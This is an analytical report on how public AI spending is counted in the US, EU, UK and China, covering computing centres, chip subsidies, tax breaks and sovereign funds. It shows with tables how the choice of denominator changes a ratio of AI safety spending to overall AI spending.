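By 2025 China had 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers, Europe and Central Asia had 44, and North America had 41, according to Stanford HAI. These counts, like spending estimates, depend on which machines are classed as public. The data cover only large clusters suited to training advanced models, and one cluster can cost many times more than another. Governments also rent time on private machines through commercial cloud services, which adds to their spending but not to the count.

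Public spending on joint projects is even harder to estimate. In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two supercomputers. The department was to host them, the companies were to supply the machines and much of the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. The public cost is mainly electricity, buildings and staff, for which the press release gives no figure.

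In China, state ownership makes it hard to separate government from corporate spending on AI. China Banking News cites an estimate, under the heading of corporate investment, that the country's technology giants and three big telecoms operators would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. The state controls the three operators, so their share is hardly private in the way that Alibaba's is, although it doesn't come from the government budget. The estimate gives no separate figure for their share.

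### Whether a computing centre belongs in the total

The R&D rules allow a supercomputer used for research to be counted, and the case for counting it is strong. Training an advanced model takes enormous computing power, so a total that included researchers' salaries but not the computers they use would miss much of the cost.

Gigafactories will be used only partly for research. In phase 1, half the computing time that EuroHPC JU buys from medium projects and 40 per cent of what it buys from large ones will go to ready-made services, such as translation and document processing, aimed mainly at public administrations and small firms. If spending is proportional to computing time, these services will account for about €440 million of the EU's €1 billion. The true figure may be higher, because ready-made services probably cost more per hour than access to processors.

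A research ratio should exclude that part for the same reason it excludes a tax office's chatbot licences. The services also include safety guardrails and tools for auditing AI systems, so a little of the €440 million is arguably safety spending, but the tender doesn't list the amount.

A government that buys a £225 million machine one year and nothing the next appears to have stopped spending on AI if the full cost is counted in the first year. Spreading the cost over five years of use gives £45 million a year, which is easier to compare with a safety team's annual budget. The gigafactory contracts already spread the cost, because the buyer pays for computing time as the centre supplies it.

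### What the chip programmes promise

Chip programmes are much larger than computing programmes, and their headline figures combine even more kinds of money. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated $52.7 billion, including $39 billion to build and equip factories and $11 billion for research. The Commerce Department could use up to $6 billion of the $39 billion to cover the expected cost of loans and guarantees worth up to $75 billion. Adding the $75 billion to the $39 billion would count the lending twice, once at face value and once at its expected cost.

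The act also created a 25 per cent tax credit for investment in chip factories. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost about $24 billion over ten years, but the credit has no cap, so the cost depends on how much companies build. Congress raised the rate to 35 per cent in July 2025. Every $100 billion of qualifying investment now costs the Treasury $35 billion, so the credit, which does not appear in any list of awards, could easily become more expensive than the grants.

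Companies receive the grants in stages as they build. Commerce finalised an award of up to $7.9 billion for Intel in November 2024, and Intel had received $2.2 billion of it by January 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, received the first $1.5 billion of an award of up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona factories at the end of 2024.

The European Chips Act of 2023 had a headline figure of €43 billion in public and private money, of which about €3.3 billion was to come from the EU budget. The larger subsidies come from national governments, and some are never paid. Germany promised Intel almost €10 billion for two factories in Magdeburg, but Intel postponed the project in 2024 and cancelled it in 2025. A total based on announcements would therefore include almost €10 billion that Germany did not spend.

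Japan's government announced in November 2024 that it would provide more than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. Roughly 6 trillion is for subsidies and research contracts. The other 4 trillion or more is for investments and loan guarantees, which cost the government money only if the investments lose money or the borrowers default.

China provides part of its support through its national chip fund. The third phase, registered in May 2024, has capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), more than the first two phases combined. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder, with 60 billion yuan, or 17 per cent. Six state-owned banks pledged a total of 114 billion yuan, and most of the rest comes from other state bodies and firms.

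Registered capital is money that shareholders have promised to pay in over time. The fund is due to last 15 years, so it averages 23 billion yuan a year, of which the finance ministry's part is 4 billion, or about $550 million. Dividing a year's safety spending by the full $47.5 billion would give a ratio about 86 times lower than dividing it by the finance ministry's average yearly contribution. The fund will probably invest faster than its average rate at first, as its predecessors did.

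### How Intel's grants became a government stake

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each, about 10 per cent of the company, for $8.9 billion. It paid with money already awarded to Intel, $5.7 billion from the unpaid part of the company's CHIPS Act grant and $3.2 billion from an award for making secure chips for the military. With the $2.2 billion that Intel had already received, government support came to $11.1 billion.

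The deal changed how the cash going to Intel is classified in the statistics, but not the amount. The OECD's R&D rules count grants but not share purchases, so an analyst who follows them would remove $8.9 billion from any total that had included the grants.

The deal gave the government shares in Intel, but it also ended the provisions under which the government could have reclaimed grant money or taken some of the profits. The value of those provisions is hard to estimate.

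Intel's shares closed at about $24.80 on the day of the announcement, making the stake worth around $10.7 billion. On paper the government had gained $1.8 billion, so a measure that subtracts the stake's value from the price paid would count the deal as negative spending. For the denominator of a safety-to-capability ratio, it makes more sense to list the $8.9 billion paid separately as equity and subtract the proceeds if the government ever sells. This is also the fairest way to treat the Chinese chip fund, because a comparison that counted Beijing's stakes as subsidies and Washington's as investments would mostly reflect that difference in classification.

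Very little of the $8.9 billion is clearly for AI. Intel earns most of its revenue from processors for personal computers and ordinary servers. It hopes to make AI chips for other companies in its new factories, but the government bought shares in the whole firm.

### Three rules for counting chip support

An analyst can leave chip subsidies out, count them in proportion to the share of chips used for AI, or count them in full. The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion for factories, of which Congress appropriated $19 billion for fiscal 2022 and $5 billion for each of the next four years. The choice therefore changes the US estimate for fiscal 2024 by up to $5 billion.

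The consultancy Deloitte estimated in its 2025 semiconductor industry outlook that chips for generative AI brought in more than $125 billion in 2024, over 20 per cent of all chip sales. The table therefore uses 20 per cent as the AI share and adds the resulting amount to the $3.9 billion that federal agencies reported for AI research that year. The last column again uses a hypothetical safety programme of $30 million.

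| Rule | Chip support counted ($ billion) | Total with AI research ($ billion) | Safety programme as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.9 | 0.77% |
| AI share of sales | 1.0 | 4.9 | 0.61% |
| All | 5.0 | 8.9 | 0.34% |

The choice would matter nearly four times as much for fiscal 2022, because the appropriation that year was $19 billion. Including the tax credit, which the table leaves out, would widen the gap between the first and last rows.

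**One option is to count none of the chip subsidies as AI spending.** The CHIPS Act was a response to the shortage that stopped car production lines in 2021, and to fear of losing access to Taiwan's factories. Much of the money has little to do with AI. Texas Instruments won up to $1.6 billion for factories that make simple chips for cars and appliances, and GlobalFoundries won up to $1.5 billion, largely for cars, communications and defence. In Dresden, the German government is giving €5 billion to a factory that TSMC is building with three European suppliers to the car and electronics industries. AI needs electricity as well as chips, but nobody counts subsidies for power stations as AI spending.

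A subsidy may also pay for a factory that the company would have built anyway. In March 2025 TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona without any new grant, although the tax credit and the threat of tariffs gave it other reasons to expand. If the first factories would have been built anyway, the grants added nothing to the supply of AI chips. This is a good reason to doubt that a subsidy increased AI capability, but a weaker reason to leave it out of a spending total, because the government spent the money either way and the total also includes research grants to laboratories that might have found other funders.

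There are two arguments for counting all chip subsidies as AI spending. The first is that advanced chips may be the scarcest input to AI, and the United States treats them as such by restricting their sale to China. The second is that modern production lines that make phone processors this year can make AI processors next year, so a government that pays for a factory gets the option of making AI chips there, whatever it produces now. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors made in Arizona, at a site that began with work for Apple.

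This argument holds only for the most advanced factories. The option has no value in Dresden, where the equipment is not advanced enough to make leading AI processors. The US Commerce Department planned to spend about $28 billion of the $39 billion on leading-edge chips, so someone who accepts the argument should count closer to 70 per cent of the money than 100.

**Counting a share** is the most reasonable rule in principle, because a factory that serves several markets supports each of them. But the share depends heavily on the measure. In its 2026 outlook, Deloitte expected AI chips to bring in about half of the industry's revenue but make up less than 0.2 per cent of the chips sold. AI's share of $5 billion would therefore be about $2.5 billion by revenue, but less than $10 million by number of chips.

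The area of silicon used would be a better measure of AI's share of a chip factory's production than revenue or the number of chips, but companies rarely publish it. Revenue overstates AI's share because the price of an AI processor includes the designer's profit, which is unrelated to the factory. Counting chips understates it because one AI processor uses far more silicon than a chip that controls a car window.

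A worldwide share is also a poor guide to any one law. TSMC told investors that AI processors accounted for close to a mid-teens percentage of its revenue in 2024. At 15 per cent, its $6.6 billion award contains about $1 billion of support for AI, while the Texas Instruments award contains almost none. Going through the awards one by one takes longer, but it avoids counting a fifth of a subsidy for washing-machine chips as AI spending. Factories in Japan differ just as widely. TSMC's first factory in Kumamoto mostly serves makers of image sensors and cars, while the state-backed start-up Rapidus is trying to make the kind of chips AI processors need.

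A ratio that compares safety research with AI research should exclude subsidies for chip factories and other production. A ratio that covers all state support for AI should include a share of the chip factory subsidies, calculated for each award and reported on a separate line so that readers can substitute their own share.

### Tax breaks, land, power and sovereign wealth

Tax exemptions cost governments money but don't appear as spending. Many American states exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, gave up $928 million this way in fiscal 2023, according to the state legislature's audit commission. That is more than the $810 million that Stanford HAI found in AI contracts and other transaction agreements across the whole US government in 2024. Most of Virginia's data centres were running ordinary websites and business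 software at the time, so only part of the $928 million supported AI, and nobody has published how much.

Forecasts of what these exemptions will cost are also unreliable. The research group Good Jobs First reported that Texas raised its estimate for fiscal 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years.

Cheap land and electricity are harder to value. In July 2025 the US Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private AI data centres. This is a subsidy only if the department charges less than the market rent. If it leased land worth $10 million a year for $2 million, the subsidy would be $8 million a year, but its accounts would show only the $2 million of income. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments in China were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. The value of these discounts depends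 on how much power the centres use, which they generally don't disclose.

Sovereign wealth funds invest a country's savings, and several have become large investors in AI. They include MGX in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which owns Humain, a company set up in 2025 to build data centres and AI models. A total that counts only government budgets would leave out most of these states' AI investment.

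A sovereign fund's stake doesn't always give AI companies new money. Norway's fund owns more than 1 per cent of Nvidia, a holding worth tens of billions of dollars, but it bought most of those shares from other investors, so Nvidia received nothing from those trades. Counting the holding would make Norway look like one of the largest public funders of AI. Estimates should therefore include only purchases where the money goes to the company itself, as it did when MGX backed Stargate.

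## Why estimates for the same country disagree

Estimates of US public spending on AI in 2023 range from $3.1 billion to about $25 billion. European totals for the same year differ by a factor of more than 100. The table lists the main figures, with euros converted at the 2023 average rate of $1.08.

| Country and year | Source | What it counts | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | NITRD | Federal agencies' AI R&D budgets | 3.1 |
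| United States, 2023 | Stanford HAI | Federal grants, contracts and other transaction agreements | 4.9 |
| United States, 2023 | Fonteneau and colleagues | AI R&D in public administration, education and health | 25 |
| Europe, 2023 | Stanford HAI | Contracts, including British ones | 0.7 |
| EU, 2023 | Fonteneau and colleagues | AI R&D in the same three industries | 5.8 |
| EU, 2023 | Fonteneau and colleagues | All ten spending items in those industries | 75 |
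| China, 2018 | Colvin and colleagues | Core AI research they could trace | 0.14 |
| China, 2018 | Acharya and Arnold | All public AI R&D | 2.0–8.4 |

Nobody seems to have published a reconciliation of these totals. Fonteneau and colleagues reviewed earlier estimates, including those from AI Watch, Brookings, Eticas and Fundstat, and concluded that they "cannot be easily compared". They suggest that searches of project databases and procurement records could help calibrate their own AI shares, but they have not yet done so. Published figures allow a rough reconciliation.

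### The United States in 2023

The first gap is the $1.7 billion between the agencies' own figures and Stanford's count of awards. Defence spending explains almost none of it. The agencies' total includes $651 million from the Defense Department and DARPA. Stanford's total includes about $850 million of contracts and other transaction agreements. If the Defense Department accounted for its usual 73 per cent of those and about 2 per cent of grants, it contributed roughly $700 million to Stanford's total, which is close to the agencies' figure.

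So the difference must be mostly in civilian grants. Stanford HAI gives each department's share of AI grants for 2024, which can be compared with the enacted budgets NITRD lists for that fiscal year.

| Department or agency | AI grants, Stanford HAI ($ billion) | AI R&D, NITRD ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 2.10 | 1.16 |
| National Science Foundation | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| Energy | 0.31 | 0.21 |
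| Commerce | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Agriculture | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The two sources nearly agree on agriculture, but Stanford's figure for the National Science Foundation (NSF) is three times the agency's own. Using enacted budgets somewhat overstates the gap, because final budgets for fiscal 2024 were 31 per cent higher across all agencies. That difference can't close the gap at NSF, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and defence together had about $2.1 billion of the final $3.9 billion, which left $1.8 billion for NSF and every other agency combined.

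Stanford's $1.9 billion exceeds even NSF's enacted budget of $1.77 billion for all computing research. This is probably because Stanford counts the full amount for a project that is only partly about AI, while NSF reports only the AI part, or nothing if it doesn't class the project as computing research.

If both sources defined AI the same way, the agencies' figures should be higher, because they also cover research by the government's own scientists, who don't need grants. The definitions therefore probably differ more than the table suggests.

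The second gap, between the agencies' $3.1 billion and the $25 billion estimate, is much bigger. The $25 billion is the 26 per cent of American AI R&D that Fonteneau and colleagues classify as public. Most of the gap comes from the assumed AI share.

Two outside figures provide a check on this. NSF's statisticians estimated that the United States spent about $940 billion in public and private money on R&D in 2023. The federal R&D budget that year was about $200 billion. The national accounts measure R&D slightly differently, so the results are approximate.

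| | Agencies' own figures | Implied by Fonteneau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Public R&D in all fields | $200 billion | $244 billion |
| AI share | 1.6% | 10.3% |
| Public AI R&D | $3.1 billion | $25 billion |

The two calculations start from similar totals for research spending, but the share counted as AI is more than six times as large in one as in the other. If the higher estimate used the agencies' share of 1.6 per cent, it would fall from $25 billion to just under $4 billion. The difference in shares therefore accounts for about $21 billion of the $22 billion gap.

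The $3.1 billion may well be too low, but the $25 billion is almost certainly too high as an estimate of what the federal government pays for. It applies one national AI share, ten per cent, to all federal research, including vaccine trials and fighter aircraft. That share is believable for some parts of government research, since NSF's own count of AI comes to about 8 per cent of its 2023 budget. But the same calculation gives about 2 per cent for NIH and less than 1 per cent for defence, and both receive far more research money than NSF. Even Stanford's search, which counts AI generously, finds AI grants worth less than 5 per cent of NIH's budget.

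The other causes are smaller, and only some of them can be sized:

- **University research without federal money.** American universities spent about $109 billion on R&D in fiscal 2023, and the federal government paid for 55 per cent of it. At an AI share of 10.3 per cent, the remaining $49 billion would contain about $5 billion of AI research, or a fifth of the higher estimate. At 1.6 per cent it would contain only $0.8 billion.
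- **Defence work outside the agencies' figures.** Acharya and Arnold cite a Bloomberg Government estimate of $4 billion for the Pentagon's AI research in fiscal 2020, up from about $1.4 billion the year before. If $4 billion were also right for 2023, replacing the reported defence figure with it would raise the agencies' total to about $6.5 billion, still only a quarter of $25 billion. The classified part can't be sized at all.
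- **Sorting by performer.** When DARPA pays a company to do research, the money appears in the agencies' total, but the higher estimate is likely to class the work as private. DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so this could affect much of its $335 million. No comparable figure exists for AI research that other agencies buy from companies.

These amounts overlap, so they can't be added together to explain the gap. The $5 billion for universities, for example, is mostly another result of the high AI share. Unlike the university money, sorting by performer slightly narrows the gap, because it removes federally funded research from the higher estimate.

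### Europe in 2023

The two European totals count almost entirely different spending. Stanford's $0.7 billion is the value of contracts that public bodies awarded, while most of the €69 billion ($75 billion) is the estimated pay of computing specialists in government, schools and hospitals. The table below brings the two closer in steps, first removing the United Kingdom from the contracts because the €69 billion covers only the EU.

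| Step | Lower total (€ billion) | Higher total (€ billion) | Higher ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.63 | 69 | 110 |
| Remove British contracts | 0.36 | 69 | 190 |
| Keep only R&D in the higher total | 0.36 | 5.4 | 15 |
| Add EU research grants to the lower total | 1.8 | 5.4 | 3 |

Limiting the higher total to R&D removes 93 per cent of the gap in euros. The EU grants, about €1.4 billion a year according to Eticas, close only another 2 per cent, but they are more significant relative to the lower total, which is much smaller than the gap. The remaining difference is €3.6 billion.

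The figures in the last row are still not directly comparable. Many of the contracts are for finished products, so they don't belong in an R&D total, and some are recorded at their maximum value. Leaving out all the contracts would change the comparison to €1.4 billion and €5.4 billion, a factor of almost four. The Eticas figure is also an average for 2014 to 2020 that includes grants to British researchers. If EU funding for AI kept growing after 2020, the grants for 2023 could be considerably larger.

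National research funding could easily account for the rest. The lower total excludes grants from Germany's and France's research agencies, as well as the money that governments give universities to allocate themselves. Eurostat put EU governments' R&D budgets at about €124 billion in 2023. If 3 per cent of that went to AI, the gap would close. Fundstat found that the Dutch Research Council put at least 10 per cent of its funding into AI projects in 2019, so 3 per cent across all fields is a modest assumption.

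The estimate of public AI R&D spending is easier to believe for the EU than for the US, even though the method is the same. The EU's €5.4 billion is about 4 per cent of its governments' R&D budgets, while the American $25 billion is almost 13 per cent of the federal R&D budget. Part of this difference probably arises because the method counts private American universities as public and some of Europe's state-funded institutes as private. Some of the fourfold American lead over the EU in public AI R&D may therefore not reflect government spending.

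No similar check supports the full €69 billion, because award records leave out the salaries that make up most of it. A survey of public employers could cover those salaries, but Fonteneau and colleagues expect direct surveys of AI investment to be complex and slow because the money is spread across so many bodies.

### China in 2018

The two estimates of Chinese research spending differ mainly because Colvin and colleagues counted only core AI projects they could trace, while Acharya and Arnold defined AI more broadly and applied their AI shares to all public research spending, including defence.

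The Chinese total also depends on which kinds of spending it includes. The table starts with the range for public R&D and adds the other kinds one at a time.

| Running total for 2018 | Low ($ billion) | High ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI R&D | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| Plus guidance fund investment in AI | 4.0 | 16.4 |
| Plus government procurement of AI | 9.6 | 22.0 |

Adding guidance funds roughly doubles both the low and high estimates of the total, but governments supply only part of the money in these funds. If they supplied only a fifth of it, the total would be $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion, not much above the figure for R&D alone.

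The procurement row is the least reliable. It uses an estimate of $5.6 billion a year from Beraja and colleagues, which is undated and so may not apply to 2018. The estimate could also cover development contracts already included in the R&D row.

Adding the procurement figure makes the estimate of Chinese spending look more certain than it is. The high total is about four times the low one in the first two rows, but only 2.3 times in the third. The ratio falls because the procurement figure is a single number rather than a range, and adding the same number to both totals brings them closer in proportion.

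The errors in the first two rows are also unlikely to cancel out. Acharya and Arnold based the AI share for guidance funds on the share in research programmes, so if they overestimated one, they probably overestimated the other.

The widest range includes General Jamieson's figure of $12 billion for China's spending on AI systems in 2017. The overlap could be a coincidence, but it shows that claims of more than $10 billion and of a few billion can both be reasonable if the larger covers purchases and investments and the smaller covers only research. Jamieson's forecast of at least $70 billion by 2020 is much harder to reconcile with any row.

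### Where the methods agree

Public spending on AI has risen, at least in the United States up to 2024. The agencies' final figures grew by 25 per cent between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024, or by about 21 per cent excluding the effect of a change in how NIH classified its data research. Stanford's total grew by 20 per cent between calendar 2023 and 2024. The amounts from the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.5, but their growth rates are nearly the same.

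The estimates agree less closely over a longer period. The agencies' figures for civilian AI research grew about two and a half times between the fiscal 2020 request and the fiscal 2023 final figure, while Stanford's total nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2023. Some of the extra growth may come from researchers and officials mentioning AI more often in their descriptions.

Comparing figures from different stages of the budget can also hide a rise in spending. NITRD's November 2024 edition seemed to show a fall from $3.12 billion in fiscal 2023 to $2.98 billion in fiscal 2024, because the 2023 figure was final and the 2024 figure was only the enacted one. The final figure for 2024, published later, showed no fall. The request for fiscal 2026 is lower than the one for 2025, so spending may not keep growing.

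Stanford's total for European AI contracts rose from $0.4 billion in 2022 to $0.7 billion in 2023 and $1.25 billion in 2024. But Fonteneau and colleagues found that public and private AI R&D spending in the EU grew by only 12.7 per cent in total between 2019 and 2023. Consumer prices rose by about 20 per cent over those years, so by this measure spending fell in real terms.

Their estimate for data and equipment more than doubled over the same period, but it fell in 2023, mainly because AI's share of patents fell. Governments and companies may not have cut their purchases that year. A top-down series like this one can miss a real change in spending or show one that never happened.

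**The United States spends more than any single European country.** Fonteneau and colleagues put all German AI R&D, including company research, at €10.8 billion in 2023, less than half their $25 billion estimate for American public AI R&D. The American estimate is probably too high, but the earlier AI Watch study used much lower AI shares and also put the United States well ahead, with €2.2 billion of public AI R&D in 2020 against €1.0 billion for the whole EU. The two studies use closely related methods, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

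Award records provide a better check. In 2023 the United States committed about $850 million through AI contracts and other transaction agreements, while the United Kingdom, the largest European buyer over the whole period, awarded about $290 million. The American lead is probably larger than these figures show, because some British contracts are recorded at their maximum value and the American figure leaves out $4 billion in grants.

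The US leads in total spending, but not on every measure per person. According to Stanford HAI, US contracts between 2013 and 2024 came to about $12 per inhabitant, or nearly $14 with other transaction agreements. The British figure was about $23, although contract ceilings inflate it. The methods also give different results for Europe as a whole. Fundstat ranked the EU's research programmes as the largest single funder of AI projects in 2019, ahead of both NIH and NSF, while the national accounts method puts US public spending on AI research far above the EU's.

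**China's public AI R&D in 2018 did not reach tens of billions of dollars.** Both teams that examined the question produced estimates well below that. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both relied largely on the same two funding programmes, and Acharya and Arnold thank Thomas Colvin, who led the other study, for comments on a draft.

The size of China's research budget is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on how anyone classified projects. The statistics bureau's lower figure for government R&D was $50.6 billion in 2017, so AI would have needed about 40 per cent of that to reach $20 billion.

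Another test is to apply the 10.3 per cent AI share from the American calculation to the finance ministry's $63.3 billion of R&D for 2018 plus the $27 billion that Acharya and Arnold allow for military research, which gives about $9 billion. That share comes from 2023, after years of growth in AI research, and was probably too high even for the United States.

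## How far the safety ratio moves with the definition

Dividing the same hypothetical safety budget by each published total shows how much a safety ratio depends on the denominator. The budget is 100 million a year, in dollars for the United States and China and euros for the EU.

| Country and year | Denominator | Amount (billion) | Safety ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Contracts and other transaction agreements | $0.81 | 12% |
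| United States, fiscal 2024 | Agencies' own AI research budgets | $3.9 | 2.6% |
| United States, 2024 | All awards found by Stanford HAI | $5.9 | 1.7% |
| United States, 2023 | Public AI R&D by the OECD's method | $25 | 0.4% |
| EU, 2023 | Contracts, without British ones | €0.36 | 28% |
| EU, 2023 | Public AI R&D by the OECD's method | €5.4 | 1.9% |
| EU, 2023 | All public AI investment by the OECD's method | €69 | 0.14% |
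| China, 2018 | Public AI R&D, low estimate | $2.0 | 5% |
| China, 2018 | Public AI R&D, high estimate | $8.4 | 1.2% |
| China, 2018 | High estimate plus guidance funds | $16.4 | 0.6% |

The highest American ratio is about 31 times the lowest. The American totals are for slightly different years, but that has little effect. If all were for 2023, the four ratios would be 12, 3.2, 2.0 and 0.4 per cent.

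The last two EU rows come from Fonteneau and colleagues, who used the same year and the same AI intensity coefficients for both. The ratio still falls from 1.9 to 0.14 per cent, only because the larger total includes salaries, software, equipment and other spending as well as research.

The Chinese ratios differ least, by a factor of eight, but only because all three rows build on one study. Colvin and colleagues could trace just $138 million of core AI research for 2018, and dividing by that would give a ratio of 72 per cent. If the safety budget were 100 million yuan instead of $100 million, it would have been worth about $14 million, and each Chinese percentage would be about a seventh of the one in the table.

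The dollar value of a percentage spending target also depends on how AI spending is defined. If the US government promised 1 per cent of its AI spending to safety, it would owe $8 million a year based on contracts, $59 million based on all awards, and about $250 million based on the OECD-style estimate.

### Adding chip subsidies and computing centres

The CHIPS Act provided $5 billion for chip factories in each of fiscal 2023 and 2024. The next table adds none, a fifth (AI's rough share of chip sales), or all of that money to the American totals, and keeps the safety budget at $100 million.

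| Denominator before chips | No chip money | A fifth | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and other transaction agreements | 12% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| Agencies' own AI research budgets | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| All awards | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Public AI R&D by the OECD's method | 0.40% | 0.38% | 0.33% |

Counting all the chip money cuts the first ratio by a factor of seven but the last by only a sixth. Whether to count chip money therefore matters much more when the starting total is narrow than when it is broad.

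Adding the same sum to every total also makes the totals appear to agree more than they do, as with Chinese procurement. The highest ratio is 31 times the lowest in the first column but only five times the lowest in the last.

With computing centres, the timing matters as well. In the first phase of the EU's gigafactory programme, the EU and national governments together would pay about €400 million a year for five years. The payments are unlikely to start before the end of 2028, but adding them to the 2023 figure for public AI R&D gives an idea of the effect:

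- Adding one year's payments lowers the ratio from 1.9 to 1.7 per cent.
- Adding the full €2 billion in the year the governments sign the contracts lowers it to 1.3 per cent.
- Adding the whole €30 billion headline, most of it private money, would wrongly lower it to 0.3 per cent.

In the United States, excluding the $205 million of computing already in the agencies' research budgets for fiscal 2024 would raise the ratio only from 2.6 to 2.7 per cent. Including the $4.2 billion that the Pentagon has requested for AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027 would change the ratio much more. If Congress approved the request and AI research stayed at the $2.8 billion requested for fiscal 2026, a $100 million safety budget would fall from 3.5 to 1.4 per cent of the total.

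### Equal safety budgets in Britain and the United States

Comparisons between countries depend on the definition even when the same one is used for all of them, because governments divide their AI money differently between research, purchases and other things. Britain looks like a fairly large spender next to the United States on one measure and a small one on another.

| Measure | Britain | United States | Britain as a share of the US |
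|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, 2024 | $454 million | $810 million | 56% |
| Public AI R&D, 2023 | €2.1 billion | €23.4 billion | 9% |

The contract figures are from Stanford HAI, and the American one includes other transaction agreements.

If each government spent $100 million a year on safety, the ratio of safety spending to AI contracts would be 22 per cent in Britain and 12 per cent in the United States, so Britain's would be 1.8 times as high. If safety spending were instead divided by public AI R&D, the ratios would be 4.3 and 0.4 per cent, and Britain's would be 11 times as high.

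Both measures have known faults, and correcting them would probably bring the two results closer. If British bodies spent only half of what their contract ceilings allow, Britain's ratio would be 3.6 times the American one instead of 1.8. If the published American R&D figure, which probably includes private universities, were twice the true one, the R&D result would fall from 11 times to 5.5. Both corrections are guesses, but they show that errors in the totals, rather than a real difference between buying AI and researching it, could explain much of the disagreement.

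### The same comparison with current safety budgets

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests advanced AI models, and these bodies' budgets are the easiest figures to find for public spending on AI safety.

For Britain, the figure used here is the £60 million planned for the AI Security Institute in 2026/27. The British science department (DSIT, 2025) plans the same amount for each year to 2029/30, after £66 million in 2025/26. The money covers the whole institute and is meant to maintain its current operations. DSIT warns that its figures are a guide and may not match actual spending.

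The figure for the United States is $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration. Congress appropriated up to that amount for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Not all of CAISI's work is safety work in the usual sense. Its plans for fiscal 2027 include tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also faster innovation and wider adoption of American AI abroad (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026).

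The next table shows these budgets divided by three denominators. The British totals are converted to pounds at the average exchange rates for 2024 ($1.28) and 2023 (€1.15).

| Denominator | Britain, £60 million | United States, $10 million | British ratio ÷ American ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, 2024 | 17% | 1.2% | 14 |
| Public AI R&D, 2023 | 3.2% | 0.04% | 81 |
| Planned or requested AI research money, 2026 | 13% | 0.35% | 37 |

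The first two rows divide current safety budgets by older totals, so they show only how the definition changes the ratio. The third comes closer to a proper safety ratio. For Britain, it uses the £1.6 billion that UKRI, the main public research funder, has allocated directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is £400 million a year, or £460 million with the institute's £60 million added. For the United States, it uses the president's $2.8 billion request for AI research in fiscal 2026.

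Even in this row, the British and American totals differ in scope. The British total covers one funder and the institute, and leaves out AI spending elsewhere in UKRI's budget. The American total covers many agencies, including defence. Without the $636 million for defence, the American ratio would be 0.46 per cent, and the British ratio would be 28 times as high.

The ranking is more certain than the size of the gap. Congress set aside $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including the money for CAISI, according to a letter from members of Congress (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026)). Even if we generously count all $55 million as safety spending, Britain still has the higher ratio in every row. To match Britain's ratio, US safety spending across all agencies would have to be about $137 million on the contract measure or about $810 million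 on the R&D measure. The total could conceivably be as high as $137 million, since other agencies also fund safety research, but the US government doesn't publish it.

The wording of the law also adds some uncertainty, because it sets a minimum for NIST's AI work but a maximum for CAISI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes it as "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. Gates and Szakal put CAISI's current level at $11.0 million, slightly above the amount in the law.

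The figures for next year differ far more. NIST has requested $28 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027. A bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, Roll Call reported. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later. Measured against the fiscal 2026 research request, $28 million would give a ratio of 1.0 per cent, $20 million 0.7 per cent and $100 million 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.35 per cent for the $10 million that Congress has appropriated. The final amount for fiscal 2027 was not yet known, because the government was still running on a temporary funding law due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

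In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)), but did not say over what period. Spread over four years, the money would raise the institute's budget to £90 million a year and the ratio in the third row from 13 to 18 per cent. If the institute received it all in one year, that year's ratio would be 31 per cent.

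### The matching rule

An analyst who includes a kind of spending in the denominator also has to include the part of it that goes to safety in the numerator. Otherwise the ratio falls every time the denominator gets broader, even if safety gets a fair share of the extra money.

Dividing CAISI's $10 million by the value of American contracts breaks this rule. Much of a testing body's budget pays its own staff, and salaries don't appear in contract records. If CAISI spent $2 million of its budget on outside contracts, the matched ratio would be 0.25 per cent, not 1.2 per cent.

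The British calculation errs in the other direction. UKRI's £400 million a year probably includes some grants for safety research, but the numerator includes only the institute. If 3 per cent of UKRI's AI money went to safety, the numerator would rise by £12 million and the ratio from 13 to about 16 per cent.

The rule matters most for computing, because one machine can cost more than several years of safety research. The example below adds the cost of the £750 million supercomputer planned for Edinburgh to the British total in stages. The machine will serve scientists across the country, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The example assumes that UKRI's £1.6 billion doesn't already pay for the machine, that it lasts five years, that half its time goes to AI, and that safety researchers use a tenth of that half.

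| Step | Safety (£ million) | All AI (£ million) | Safety ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research money only | 60 | 460 | 13.0% |
| Add the whole price in one year | 60 | 1,210 | 5.0% |
| Spread the price over five years | 60 | 610 | 9.8% |
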